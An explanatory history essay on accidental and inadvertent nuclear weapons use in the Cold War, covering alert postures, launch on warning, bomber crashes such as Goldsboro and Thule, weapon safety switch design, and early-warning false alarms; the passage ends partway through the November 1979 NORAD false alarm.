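# Accidental nuclear weapons use in the Cold War, and what it suggests about deploying new weapons under tension

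## How nuclear weapons were kept ready, and what counts as nearly using one by accident

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union built arsenals of thousands of nuclear weapons and kept part of them ready to fire at short notice. They did this to deter attack, since a government that expects devastating retaliation has little reason to strike first. But weapons kept ready can also explode or be launched unintentionally. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, bombers crashed with nuclear bombs aboard, and warning systems gave false alarms of missile attacks. A near miss is an episode in which a nuclear weapon could have exploded or left its launcher unintentionally but did not. No unintended nuclear explosion is known from the Cold War, so historians have learned about the danger from near misses and the procedures that produced them.

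### Bombers in the air, missiles in silos

American and Soviet planners both feared a surprise attack. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) flies between the two countries in about half an hour, and a missile fired from a submarine near the coast arrives sooner. An attacker could hope to destroy bombers on their runways and missiles in their silos.

The United States relied first on aircraft. Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the US Air Force that ran the bombers and land-based missiles, kept some bombers in the air around the clock with nuclear bombs aboard, so that an attack on their bases could not destroy them. It ended this airborne alert in 1968. The Pentagon attributed the decision to accidents, above all the crashes at Palomares in Spain and Thule in Greenland, to rising costs, and to newer missiles that could survive an attack and respond quickly. Its explanation is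 reprinted, with critical notes, in the Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981). Other bombers stayed on alert on the ground. There is no good evidence that the Soviet Union kept armed bombers in the air in the same way. In Britain, from February 1962, each squadron of nuclear bombers kept one fully armed aircraft at fifteen minutes' readiness, according to Lewis and Aghlani (2016), in *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons*.

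Missiles then took over the most urgent targets. SAC's early Atlas and Titan missiles burned liquid fuel, but the Minuteman, which reached its first silos in the autumn of 1962, burned solid fuel and could launch almost immediately. Air Force Secretary Eugene Zuckert told President Kennedy that a complex of twenty Minutemen on normal alert could launch within thirty seconds, according to records published by the National Security Archive (2019), a Washington research institute that collects declassified documents.

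### Launch on warning

Missiles that fast allowed a government to fire before it had lost anything. Launch on warning means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has landed. (The US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined "launch under attack" identically.)

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a set of radars that the United States deployed in the early 1960s, gave about fifteen minutes' notice of an attack. Satellites that detect missile launches, in service from the early 1970s, gave nearly thirty. In that time officers had to judge whether the warning was real, reach the president, obtain a decision and pass it to the launch crews. Estimates of how long the last step took differ widely. Analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas allowed four minutes to decode and transmit the command and eleven for the crews to authenticate and execute it, which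 together would take up the whole radar warning. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later the policy's most persistent critic, thought that the launch took three minutes at most. Commander James Martin told a government advisory committee that the president would have about twenty minutes to decide.

Supporters valued the ability to launch on warning as a deterrent. Soviet warheads would have achieved nothing by hitting empty silos, and Harold Brown, later secretary of defense, argued in 1970 that this prospect made such an attack "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. Critics objected that the warning might be wrong. Analysts for the National Security Council had noted, before the first warning radars were ready, that a ballistic missile can't turn back as a bomber can. In 1969 Lawrence Lynn, who worked for the same council, reported that half of the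 initial reports from one type of radar were false. He thought the new satellites might produce one false alarm a year, which was a great improvement but still worrying for a force that might fire in response. Ten years later the White House aide William Odom wrote that the sensors were "just not good enough" to tell the United States whether its missiles were being attacked. He added that the American missiles would mostly hit Soviet silos that were already empty.

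An alternative to launch on warning was to build forces that could absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) called for forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory". American policy ended up between the two. The Carter administration added a launch-under-attack option to the nuclear war plan in the late 1970s. In a directive on the subject, President Reagan stated that the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but should leave Soviet planners unsure. Soviet intentions are much harder to establish because Soviet strategy is, in the National Security Archive's words, "largely undocumented". Evidence suggests that Soviet officials at first thought their warning systems too poor for a quick launch. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to their posture once the systems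 improved.

The policy matters because it determines how much harm a false alarm can do. A government that waits for the first explosion has time to discover that a computer is faulty, but one that plans to launch before the missiles land has to find the fault within a few minutes.

### Alert levels and the Cuban missile crisis

Readiness also rose and fell with politics. From the Berlin crisis of 1948 onwards, the United States put its forces on alert "almost routinely" to deter adversaries or back up its diplomacy, according to the National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs*. In 1959 the Pentagon put these alerts on a common scale, the Defense Condition (DEFCON) system, in which a lower number means higher readiness. *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* (Burr and Kimball, 2022) describes DEFCON 4 as the usual level and DEFCON 2 as one step short of a general war posture. A former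 bomber crewman wrote in Air & Space Magazine that at DEFCON 1, SAC's crews would have been dropping bombs. Worldwide increases in readiness were rare. Smithsonian Magazine lists four: in May 1960, after a summit in Paris collapsed; during the Cuban missile crisis; in October 1973, during the Arab–Israeli war; and on 11 September 2001.

The Cuban missile crisis was the most dangerous of them and included several near misses. In October 1962 the United States discovered that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was secretly placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade and ordered US forces to DEFCON 3, as Defense Media Network recounts. SAC then went to DEFCON 2, the only time US forces reached that level in the Cold War. By 24 October it had 1,436 bombers, 145 missiles and about 2,900 nuclear weapons ready for Soviet targets, with 65 armed bombers always in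 the air, according to SAC's own history, which William Burr describes in *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis*. Britain had 59 of its 60 Thor missiles at fifteen minutes' readiness. The Soviet Union also raised its alert level, though Burr and Kimball judge that it did not go as high. On 27 October, "Black Saturday", a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. Khrushchev agreed the next day to withdraw his missiles. SAC's bombers and missiles stayed on high alert until 24 November.

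### Always and never

The people who ran these forces had conflicting instructions to ensure that nuclear weapons would always work when the proper authority ordered their use and never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never dilemma. Scott Sagan, who studied the safety record of the US arsenal, concluded that political leaders had asked the military commands "to do the impossible" (quoted in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*).

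Safety and readiness conflicted even in small details. In many early American bombs the nuclear material sat in a removable capsule, which crews normally carried apart from the weapon. With the capsule out, a crash could set off the conventional explosive but could not cause a nuclear explosion. However, someone had to insert the capsule before the bomb could be used. A coded lock on a warhead involves a similar trade-off, because it stops a rogue crew but would also stop a loyal crew that never received the code. When SAC planners considered a policy of firing on warning in 1968, they found that launching quickly enough would require changes to the safety rules and the crews' checklists.

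"Never" can fail in different ways, and the remedies have little in common.

- Accidental use is a detonation or launch that nobody ordered, caused by a technical fault or mishap: a bomber crashes, and the impact sets off the bomb it is carrying.
- Unauthorised use is a launch or detonation by people who hold the weapon but lack the authority to use it: a submarine captain fires a nuclear torpedo without permission.
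- Inadvertent use is a deliberate order to fire, given because of a false belief: a president launches missiles because a computer has reported an attack that does not exist.

Each category needs different safeguards. A safety switch inside a bomb does not correct a faulty warning computer, and better radar would not stop a captain from firing without permission. Real episodes can fit more than one category, as when a captain fires without permission because he wrongly believes that war has begun. Officials and scholars also use the terms more loosely than they are defined here. The Pentagon counts unauthorised launches as "accidents", and many writers call any use that comes from error "inadvertent".

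### What the lists count

Most discussions of the danger start from one of two lists, and no episode appears on both.

The Pentagon's list, completed in early 1981, contains 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons since 1950. An explosion at a Titan II missile silo in Arkansas in September 1980 prompted it, according to Unredacted (2013), the National Security Archive's blog. The Pentagon used a broad definition, counting any unexpected event that involved a nuclear weapon or component and resulted in, for example, a fire, an explosion of any kind, contamination, or the loss of the weapon. In eleven of the first twelve entries, which run from 1950 to February 1958, either the bomb had no live nuclear capsule in it or the accident involved only capsules. Those eleven include deaths, fires and lost weapons, but none was a narrowly avoided nuclear explosion. The Pentagon stated that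 no accident had ever produced even a partial nuclear detonation.

The test is also narrow, because it excludes false alarms, which damage no weapon. The total has also changed over time. Maggelet and Oskins (2014), in *How Many Broken Arrows?*, trace it from 17 accidents in 1968 to 27 in 1977 and then 32, and point out that it still omits four launch accidents with Thor missiles at Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962. ("Broken arrow" is the military's code term for a nuclear weapon accident.) Officials also removed cases, such as a 1966 accident in which a warhead came off a Navy missile and fell about eight feet, which they reclassified as a less serious "incident". Counts that include events below the official threshold are far larger. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study which found that at least 1,200 American weapons had been involved in incidents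 of some kind between 1950 and 1968.

The other list comes from Chatham House, a foreign-affairs institute in London. Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014), in *Too Close for Comfort*, describe thirteen cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002 and deliberately leave out accidents to weapons. Grouped by what went wrong, the thirteen look like this:

| Source of the danger | Cases in Lewis and colleagues |
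|---|---|
| A false or misread sign of attack | A captured spy's telephone signal, November 1962; US warning-system alarms, November 1979 and June 1980; a Soviet warning-system alarm, September 1983; NATO's Able Archer exercise, November 1983; a Norwegian research rocket, January 1995 |
| Doubtful control over weapons | Soviet submarines near Cuba, October 1962; the attempted coup in Moscow, August 1991 |
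| Escalation of a conflict | British forces on alert and "Black Saturday", both October 1962; the Arab–Israeli war, October 1973; the Kargil crisis between India and Pakistan, 1999; the India–Pakistan standoff, 2001–02 |

The five cases in the bottom row differ from the rest. Black Saturday was partly accidental, since one of the U-2s had strayed by mistake, but in the other four governments mostly knew what they were doing. Britain readied its bombers and missiles on purpose. In 2002 President Musharraf of Pakistan refused to rule out using nuclear weapons first, as a deliberate signal to India. Such crises made mistakes more likely, but the main danger was that a leader would choose to use a nuclear weapon. Lewis and colleagues left out the Berlin crisis of 1961 because deliberate moves by each side, rather than misperception, had driven it. Applied strictly, that reasoning would also exclude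 some of the cases they kept.

Some of the entries also have little substance. Under the heading of the 1973 war, the shorter version by Lewis and Aghlani describes devices that Israel assembled on the eve of a different war, in 1967. That version has twelve cases instead of thirteen because it treats the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 as one. Adding the two main lists would give 45 episodes, but the total would not be a meaningful measure, because a plane crash with an incomplete bomb aboard and a war scare in Kashmir do not belong in a single accident rate.

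Any count is also skewed because countries disclose such different amounts, and the United States and Britain look accident-prone partly because they have disclosed more. Even American disclosure is limited and slow. The Pentagon's list covers only American weapons, and the Pentagon withholds the location of every overseas accident except Palomares and Thule. The Air Force took more than thirteen years to answer the request for SAC's history of the Cuban crisis, and another five to settle the appeal. The American record is still more open than the Soviet one, much of which remains closed. Lewis and colleagues found little public information about incidents in China or North Korea. They warn against taking this lack of information as a sign of safety, and suspect that their cases may be "only the visible part of a much larger iceberg".

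We therefore cannot estimate the probability of accidental use from these episodes, but each one shows how a safeguard failed or held, and what sort of weapon it was guarding. Crews were familiar with much of the equipment, but some of it was new to them. In October 1962, SAC put its first Minuteman missiles on alert during the Cuban missile crisis, while contractors were still at the silos. The question is whether such episodes are evidence about new weapons fielded in a hurry, or only about the particular bombs, radars and submarines involved.

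## Crashes and fires: the safety devices inside the bomb

In the late 1950s the United States began to replace bombs that had removable capsules of nuclear material with "sealed-pit" weapons, which had the material permanently inside. SAC flew these new weapons on airborne alert in the early 1960s. Crews no longer had to assemble a bomb on the way to the target, but a crashing bomber now carried everything needed for a nuclear explosion, and only switches kept the parts from working.

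In March 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of accidental detonation a "negligible factor", because four separate control mechanisms had to operate before a bomb could go off. An officer who briefed President Eisenhower that August said the probability "approaches zero". Both statements appear in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). Less than three years later, a crash in North Carolina defeated all but one of a bomb's safety mechanisms.

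### How a Mark 39 bomb fired

A hydrogen bomb explodes in two stages. A shell of conventional explosive squeezes the first stage until it starts a nuclear chain reaction, whose energy sets off the second stage. The squeeze has to be even, so the detonators around the shell must fire at almost the same moment. A unit called the firing set supplies the strong electrical pulse they need. Most of the safety devices in a bomb of this period were meant to keep electricity away from the firing set.

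The Mark 39 Mod 2, with a yield of about four megatons, went through six steps on its way to a full explosion:

1. The crew pulls safing pins out of the bomb with a cord (a lanyard) that runs to the cockpit. They also send a 28-volt signal that turns the arm/safe switch inside the bomb from "safe" to "arm".
2. As the bomb drops away, rods slide out of it and trigger a pulse generator. This starts a low-voltage battery and a 42-second timer. If the pins are still in place, the rods cannot move.
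3. When the bomb has fallen far enough, a pressure switch closes and passes the battery's current to the arm/safe switch. A bomb that stays in the aircraft or on the runway never gets this far.
4. If the arm/safe switch is at "arm", the current goes on to a second switch, which connects the firing set to a high-voltage battery. If it is at "safe", the current stops.
5. The timer runs out and starts the high-voltage battery, which charges the firing set to 2,500 volts. The delay gives the bomber time to get away.
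6. The ground crushes a switch in the bomb's nose, and the firing set discharges into the detonators.

Once the pins were out, any bomb that fell from high enough would start its batteries, run its timer and close its nose switch. That left the arm/safe switch as the only device whose position depended on the crew. The high-voltage switch gave no separate protection, because the current that operated it came through the arm/safe switch.

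### Goldsboro, January 1961

Around midnight on 23 January 1961, a B-52 on airborne alert sprang a fuel leak in its right wing. The crew turned back to their base near Goldsboro, North Carolina, but lost control on the approach and bailed out. Five of the eight survived. The aircraft broke apart, and two Mark 39 bombs fell from it.

Engineers from Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapons' electrical and safety systems, examined what was left of the bombs. Their reports from February 1961 describe how far each bomb got toward detonating. The National Security Archive (2022) has posted the reports with details that officials had long withheld.

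| Arming step | First bomb | Second bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Safing pins come out | Yes | Yes |
| Pulse generator and low-voltage battery start | Yes | Yes |
| Parachute opens | Yes | No |
| Pressure switch closes | Yes | Partly |
| Timer runs for 42 seconds | Yes | No, 12 to 15 seconds |
| Arm/safe switch turns to "arm" | No | No, though the impact turned its indicator to "arm" |
| High-voltage battery starts | Yes | No |
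| Firing set charges | No | No |
| Nose switch closes | Yes | Yes |

The twisting of the bomb bay pulled out the first bomb's pins, much as a crew would have done, and the bomb then behaved as if it had been dropped on purpose. It landed upright under its parachute, almost undamaged. "When it hit the ground, it tried to fire," a Sandia engineer recalls in a laboratory film transcribed in *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013). The firing set had no charge to release because the arm/safe switch had stayed at "safe". The National Security Archive calls this switch the T-249, but the T-249 was the control box aboard the aircraft. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, estimates that an explosion at ground level could have spread fatal levels of fallout over nearly a thousand square miles.

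The second bomb was less dangerous than the first, though it looked more alarming. It hit a muddy field at high speed and broke up. After days of digging, the disposal team found the bomb's arm/safe switch with the indicator at "arm". Laboratory tests showed that the impact had turned the indicator and broken the electrical contacts. The bomb could not have exploded in any case, because it reached the ground before its timer had run out. Later accounts have confused the details. A 1987 Sandia review reports that this bomb's conventional explosive detonated, but Sandia's *Accident Report of B52G Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base North Carolina* (1961) records no detonation of either weapon. The bomb's second stage is still underground, and the government bought an easement that forbids digging there.

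The best-known judgement on the accident is a 1969 memorandum by Parker Jones, a supervisor at Sandia, who wrote it to correct a popular account of the crash. He found mistakes in the account, including an exaggerated yield, but agreed that the country had come close to disaster. The memorandum stayed secret until the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it for his book *Command and Control*. According to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013), Jones counted four safety mechanisms in the bomb. One had no effect in the air, and the aircraft's break-up defeated two more. That left "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". Jones thought it credible that a short circuit during the break-up could have turned that switch to "arm", and he concluded that the bomb was not safe enough for airborne alert.

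Sandia's engineers agree on what happened inside the bomb but differ over how alarming it was. The 1961 team called the arm/safe switch the "primary safing device" and found that it had operated as designed. On that view, the switch prevented an explosion as intended, and the pins were an extra precaution. Bill Stevens, who later ran Sandia's nuclear safety department, said in the film that some people could say the bomb "worked exactly like designed" and others that every switch but one had operated. Doubters outside the laboratory have argued that a crash can hardly set off all the detonators at once. Wellerstein answers that this is irrelevant, because the danger at Goldsboro was that the bomb's own circuits would fire them in the normal way.

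The case for Jones's reading rests on how the same kind of switch worked elsewhere. The laboratory counted about thirty incidents in which a ready/safe switch moved to "arm" unintentionally. *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a history by the Sandia engineer Weaver, attributes them to shorted wires and to crew members who bumped the control or played with it when they were bored. If the switch in the first bomb at Goldsboro had moved this way, the bomb would have exploded with its full force. "It worked as designed" is therefore a weak defence, since the design was known to fail. But we can't calculate a probability of failure without knowing on how many flights the switches worked properly, and the engineers' figure doesn't include that total.

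Sandia already had a partial remedy, a modification that would stop the low-voltage battery from starting while the switch was at "safe". Officials had approved it in January 1960, a year before the crash, but technicians had not yet fitted it to the two bombs. A few weeks after Goldsboro, another B-52 crashed near Yuba City, California, with modified bombs aboard, and the battery in one of them started anyway. Investigators suspected a short circuit that bypassed the new switch.

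### Why several safeguards can fail together

The Joint Chiefs had been reassured by the number of mechanisms that would all have to operate. That reasoning holds only if the mechanisms fail independently. In a common-mode failure, one cause defeats several safeguards that were thought to be independent.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a bomb has three safety switches and each fails in one crash out of 100. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same crash is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million. But suppose that one failure in ten has a cause that defeats all three switches, such as a fire that melts the insulation on their wires. That happens in 1/10 × 1/100 of crashes, so all three switches fail together about once in 1,000 crashes. This is about a thousand times more often than if the failures were independent, although each switch is as reliable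 as before. A fourth switch of the same kind would hardly help, because the fire would defeat it too.

At Goldsboro the shared cause was the break-up of the aircraft. It pulled the pins and released the bomb, and the fall then operated the remaining safety devices except for one switch. That switch was exposed to the same cause, because its control wire ran through the wreck. The 1987 Sandia review asked how anyone could be sure that a wire perhaps tens of feet long would never touch a 28-volt source in a crash, when an aircraft is full of them.

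### Palomares, Thule and Damascus

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker above Palomares, a village on the Mediterranean coast of Spain, and seven airmen died. One of its four hydrogen bombs landed more or less intact, and another sank in the sea, where searchers recovered it in April. The conventional explosive in the other two went off on impact and scattered plutonium. The United States shipped some 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation back home. In 1958 Lewis Strauss, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons development, had warned that sealed-pit weapons could scatter plutonium in this way.

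The crash at Palomares tested a protection that had played no part at Goldsboro. If the explosive shell goes off at one point instead of all round, it should blow the nuclear material apart without squeezing it enough to start a large chain reaction. Engineers call a weapon with this property one-point safe. The two bombs at Palomares produced no nuclear explosion. That is encouraging, but two successes can't show that the odds of a nuclear explosion are as low as the one in a million the Pentagon later required.

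The crash at Thule, in north-west Greenland, matters mainly because it happened near the early-warning radar that had raised a false alarm in 1960. SAC kept a B-52 over the radar at all hours so that, if the station went silent, the crew could tell headquarters whether an attack had destroyed it. On 21 January 1968 fire broke out aboard the bomber, and the crew ejected. One man died. The aircraft hit the sea ice about seven miles from the runway, and its four hydrogen bombs broke up and burned. Clean-up crews had to remove 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow and water.

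Had the aircraft crashed into the radar station, headquarters could have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same moment, as it would in a surprise attack. A nuclear explosion there would have looked almost exactly like one. SAC had posted the bomber as a check on the radar, yet one accident could have disabled both, a common-mode failure on a larger scale than one in a bomb's wiring. A 1959 Sandia study, quoted by the National Security Archive, had warned more generally that an accident "might be mistaken for the opening round of an unannounced nuclear war". The bomber missed the station by miles and no bomb exploded with nuclear force, so nobody had to interpret a simultaneous loss of contact with both.

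SAC cancelled airborne alert the next day, but that did not make missiles any safer. In September 1980 a repairman at a Titan II silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy wrench socket during routine maintenance. It fell about seventy feet, bounced and punctured a fuel tank. More than eight hours later the fuel vapour exploded, killing one man. The blast threw the missile through the silo door, and it landed about a thousand feet away, according to *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* by Plummer and Greenwood, who are also Sandia engineers. The warhead survived intact. A dropped tool was enough to cause this accident, without an alert flight or international crisis, because the missile was kept permanently full of fuel. Plummer and Greenwood observe that accidents often imitate the conditions of real use. That applies even more to Goldsboro, since a bomb that tumbles out of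 a broken aircraft falls much like one that a crew has dropped.

Recovery work can be dangerous too. In December 1964, at a Minuteman silo in South Dakota, a fuse that someone had repeatedly removed and put back set off a small rocket, which knocked the warhead 75 feet to the floor. The Air Force was ready to hoist it out at once, but a laboratory official advised waiting for specialists who knew the design. They insulated the warhead from the crane because they feared static electricity might set it off.

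### Strong links and weak links

Before Palomares and Thule, officials had not agreed on how safe a nuclear weapon should be. An early Pentagon study assumed that the public would accept nuclear accidents about as often as major earthquakes. It therefore proposed a limit of one accidental explosion in 100,000 years for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 years for atomic bombs. In 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, set much stricter limits, which still apply. The chance of a nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal storage and service, or one in a million in a crash or fire. The second limit applies once an accident has happened, so nobody could meet it by arguing that crashes are rare.

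Walske also required every weapon to be one-point safe, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear yield. Engineers were already working towards this in 1959, about nine years before it became a general rule. Some earlier American designs would not have met this standard, according to Wellerstein.

Sandia's safety department soon found that no one could show whether the existing weapons met the new limits. There had been too few accidents to estimate the risk statistically, and the calculations rested on guesses, for example that solder would melt in a fire and break the circuit. Plummer and Greenwood wrote that designers had been "expecting the accident to manufacture" a safety device out of charred insulation and melted solder. But when the engineers burned and crushed real components, melting circuit boards formed new connections and wires from opposite sides of a warhead touched.

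Their solution, which they worked out in the years around 1970, was to make safety depend on a few parts that would fail in a predictable way. A strong barrier surrounds the firing set and detonators and keeps out stray electricity. The only way through is a strong link, a rugged mechanical switch. A steady 28 volts won't open it. It needs a pattern of pulses, often 24 of them, that a crash is most unlikely to produce by chance, and a wrong pulse locks most versions in the safe position. (The pattern keeps out stray current; the coded locks that keep out unauthorised people are a different device.)

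No barrier survives every fire, so the weapon also contains a weak link, a part it needs in order to work, such as a capacitor made of material with a low melting point. In a fuel fire, the capacitor melts before the barrier or the strong link fails, so the weapon no longer works by the time electricity can get in.

Most weapons have two strong links of different types, so that a single cause is less likely to defeat both. Designers use this to justify multiplying the odds, so that two systems that each fail once in 1,000 accidents would both fail once in a million. Weaver stresses that this holds only if the failures are independent, which gets harder to ensure as a design grows more complex. In the first generation, the weak link did not always sit next to the strong link, so a local hot spot could ruin the strong link before the weak link failed.

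The first strong links date from about 1973. In 1990, more than twenty years after Sandia's engineers first recommended the approach, only half the weapons in the American stockpile had them. Insensitive high explosive, which is much less likely to go off in a fire or impact, has been adopted even more slowly. It addresses the problem seen at Palomares, and designers took it up after the safety review of the late 1960s, but in 2014 Weaver still listed it among the improvements that future weapons might include. Airborne alert did not end until seven years after Goldsboro, following two more accidents, although ending it required no new technology.

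### Why the armed forces resisted

The main military objection was reliability, the "always" in the always/never dilemma. When Sandia proposed extra switches for missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army at first refused for this reason. In 1959 General Thomas Power, the head of SAC, wrote of "a point of balance" between safety on one side and reliability and quick reaction on the other. His concern had merit, and he did not oppose every change. He wanted to remove the lanyards attached to the safing pins, which later helped pull the pins out at Goldsboro.

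Some of the resistance had more to do with pride and authority. Sandia's staff called one of their switches a "goofproofer", and Air Force officers told them bluntly that the service had no "goof off" personnel. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, warned in writing that seven types of aircraft-delivered weapon needed modification or retirement. To support this, his colleagues showed officials a board of burned and crushed components. The National Security Archive quotes Stevens recalling that defence officials "reacted so angrily" that their comments made no sense. They took the briefing as an attack on how they managed the stockpile.

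Cost also delayed the safety changes. Almost every weapon in the stockpile of the 1970s needed some alteration, and Weaver notes that even the weapons laboratories were reluctant to undertake such an expensive programme. Senior officials reasoned that because no weapon had ever gone off by accident, they could commission more studies and wait for better designs to replace the old ones. The Pentagon did not accept Sandia's recommendations, even in principle, until 1979. One of the four weapons that Sandia considered most urgent was the B28 bomb, the type that had burned at Thule.

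Most of this account comes from the engineers who wanted the changes. PBS's *The Accident Report* presents Stevens and Bob Peurifoy, Sandia's leading advocate of weapon safety, as shocked by what they found. Stevens's history of the subject is personal and names his opponents. Officers who had to guarantee that the weapons would work might describe the same delays differently.

Still, the record of one weapon supports the engineers. The Short-Range Attack Missile (SRAM) sat aboard B-52s on ground alert, next to large quantities of jet fuel. Senior officials responded to questions about the safety of its warhead with what Stevens called "evasive actions." By 1990 Senator John Glenn had taken an interest, the directors of the weapons laboratories had testified to Congress, and the *Washington Post* had exposed the problem. That year, sixteen years after Fowler's letter, Defense Secretary Richard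 Cheney permanently banned loading the missile on alert bombers in peacetime.

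## False alarms from radars, satellites and computers

Inadvertent use can happen when a government wrongly believes it is under attack, even if every bomb and missile works properly. During the Cold War, such a belief was most likely to come from the early-warning system of radars, satellites and computers. Around 1980, American officers held about seven conference calls a day to discuss the system's signals. Almost all were routine, but a few false alarms escalated much further.

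### From the sensor to the president

Two senators investigated the American warning system after it twice reported a Soviet attack in June 1980. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), explains that a satellite detected the heat of a missile's motor soon after launch, and a ground radar was expected to detect the missile itself some minutes later. Engineers call this use of two kinds of sensor "dual phenomenology". Because the sensors respond to different physical effects, something that causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other.

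The data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US–Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD's computers analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: SAC headquarters in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and a reserve centre in Maryland. The satellites and the newest submarine-warning radars also sent data directly to all four posts. Officers outside NORAD therefore had two sets of figures for an attack from submarines, one directly from the sensors and one processed by NORAD. They had only NORAD's processed figures from the northern radars that watched for ICBMs.

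When something looked threatening, or merely odd, the duty officers conferred by telephone. There were three levels of conference:

| Conference | Who took part | Number held, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | 3,703 routine, plus 147 on possible threats to North America |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers, up to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | 4 |
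| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | None, then or earlier |

The sensors had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so other sources of heat kept setting them off. Officers dismissed nearly all of these signals at the lowest level. Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real objects. On 15 March 1980 a Soviet submarine crew fired four missiles in a training exercise, and the area where one might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, as Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*.

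At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, a White House aide who doubted that the warning systems were good enough to justify a launch. A West Coast radar had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom recounted this in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), a memorandum to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. The radar had actually detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. Under the rules, the duty officer should also have brought Brzezinski and the secretary of defense into the call. Odom found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

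Faults in NORAD's equipment caused the remaining two conferences, in November 1979 and June 1980, although no sensor had detected anything. NORAD's spokesmen thought its computers or communications sent out false information two or three times a year. They couldn't be more exact because nobody had kept records of such faults before June 1980.

### The Moon over Norway, October 1960

The radar at Thule, near the site of a 1968 B-52 crash, was the first of three stations planned for the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, according to the Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS*. On 5 October 1960, while the station was still new, NORAD's screens showed more than a hundred objects moving across the pole towards the United States. Warning satellites were a decade away, so NORAD could not check the radar against another kind of sensor.

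It is unclear how close anyone came to acting. Time's review of a television re-enactment of that night said that some of the staff thought of telephoning Washington to advise retaliation. An earlier Time article, *Reaching for the Moon*, describes bombers poised on the runways and an engineer named Holmes, out of bed at home in New Jersey, listening to a description of the signals over the telephone. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Moon and Nuclear War* notes that in some versions the officers calmly checked the system, while others mention a "sense of panic". A television re-enactment is poor evidence of what officers were thinking, and the National Security Archive's researchers concluded that NORAD quickly understood the report to be false.

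The objects did not behave like missiles. A computer tracking a real missile can estimate where it came from and where it will land, but it could do neither for these. Khrushchev's location was a second clue. *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, an article from Today I Found Out, reports that Roy Slemon, the officer in charge at NORAD, asked where the Soviet leader was. Khrushchev was in New York, at the United Nations, and was unlikely to order a massive attack on the country he was visiting. As popular history, the article is a weak source for this conversation.

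Investigators later found that the radar was more powerful than expected and had picked up echoes from the rising Moon. In one sense it had worked properly, because it had detected a large object coming over the horizon where a Soviet attack would have appeared. Within a few weeks, scientists had a reliable way to prevent the error.

### A test attack on live screens, November 1979

NORAD tested new software on the same computer system it used to warn of attack. On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack from one of these tests appeared on the live displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. According to the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 incoming missiles, including more than 200 from submarines.

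NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was simulated, because simulations are designed to look real. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to Carter in a report that Odom (1979) passed on in *NORAD False Alarm*. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed discrepancies within sixty seconds, because they could compare NORAD's picture with data straight from the sensors. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had found none of the 200 submarine missiles.

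Brown wrote that the threat assessment conference reached a firm conclusion less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives three minutes for the false transmission and eight before NORAD was confident that there was no attack. Both times to reach a conclusion are uncomfortably long for missiles from submarines, since Odom had counted on four or five minutes the month before.

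Meanwhile ten fighters had taken off. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that the airborne command post from which the president would direct a nuclear war also took off, without the president. Sources disagree about whether the alert level of nuclear forces was raised. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised it for any of them. The New York Times reported a "low level alert" at missile bases, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association (2019) writes that bombers and missiles "went on full alert". Brown wasn't disinterested, because he wanted to reassure the president, but he was writing a secret report with the military's records at hand. An article written forty years later isn't enough evidence for a "full alert".

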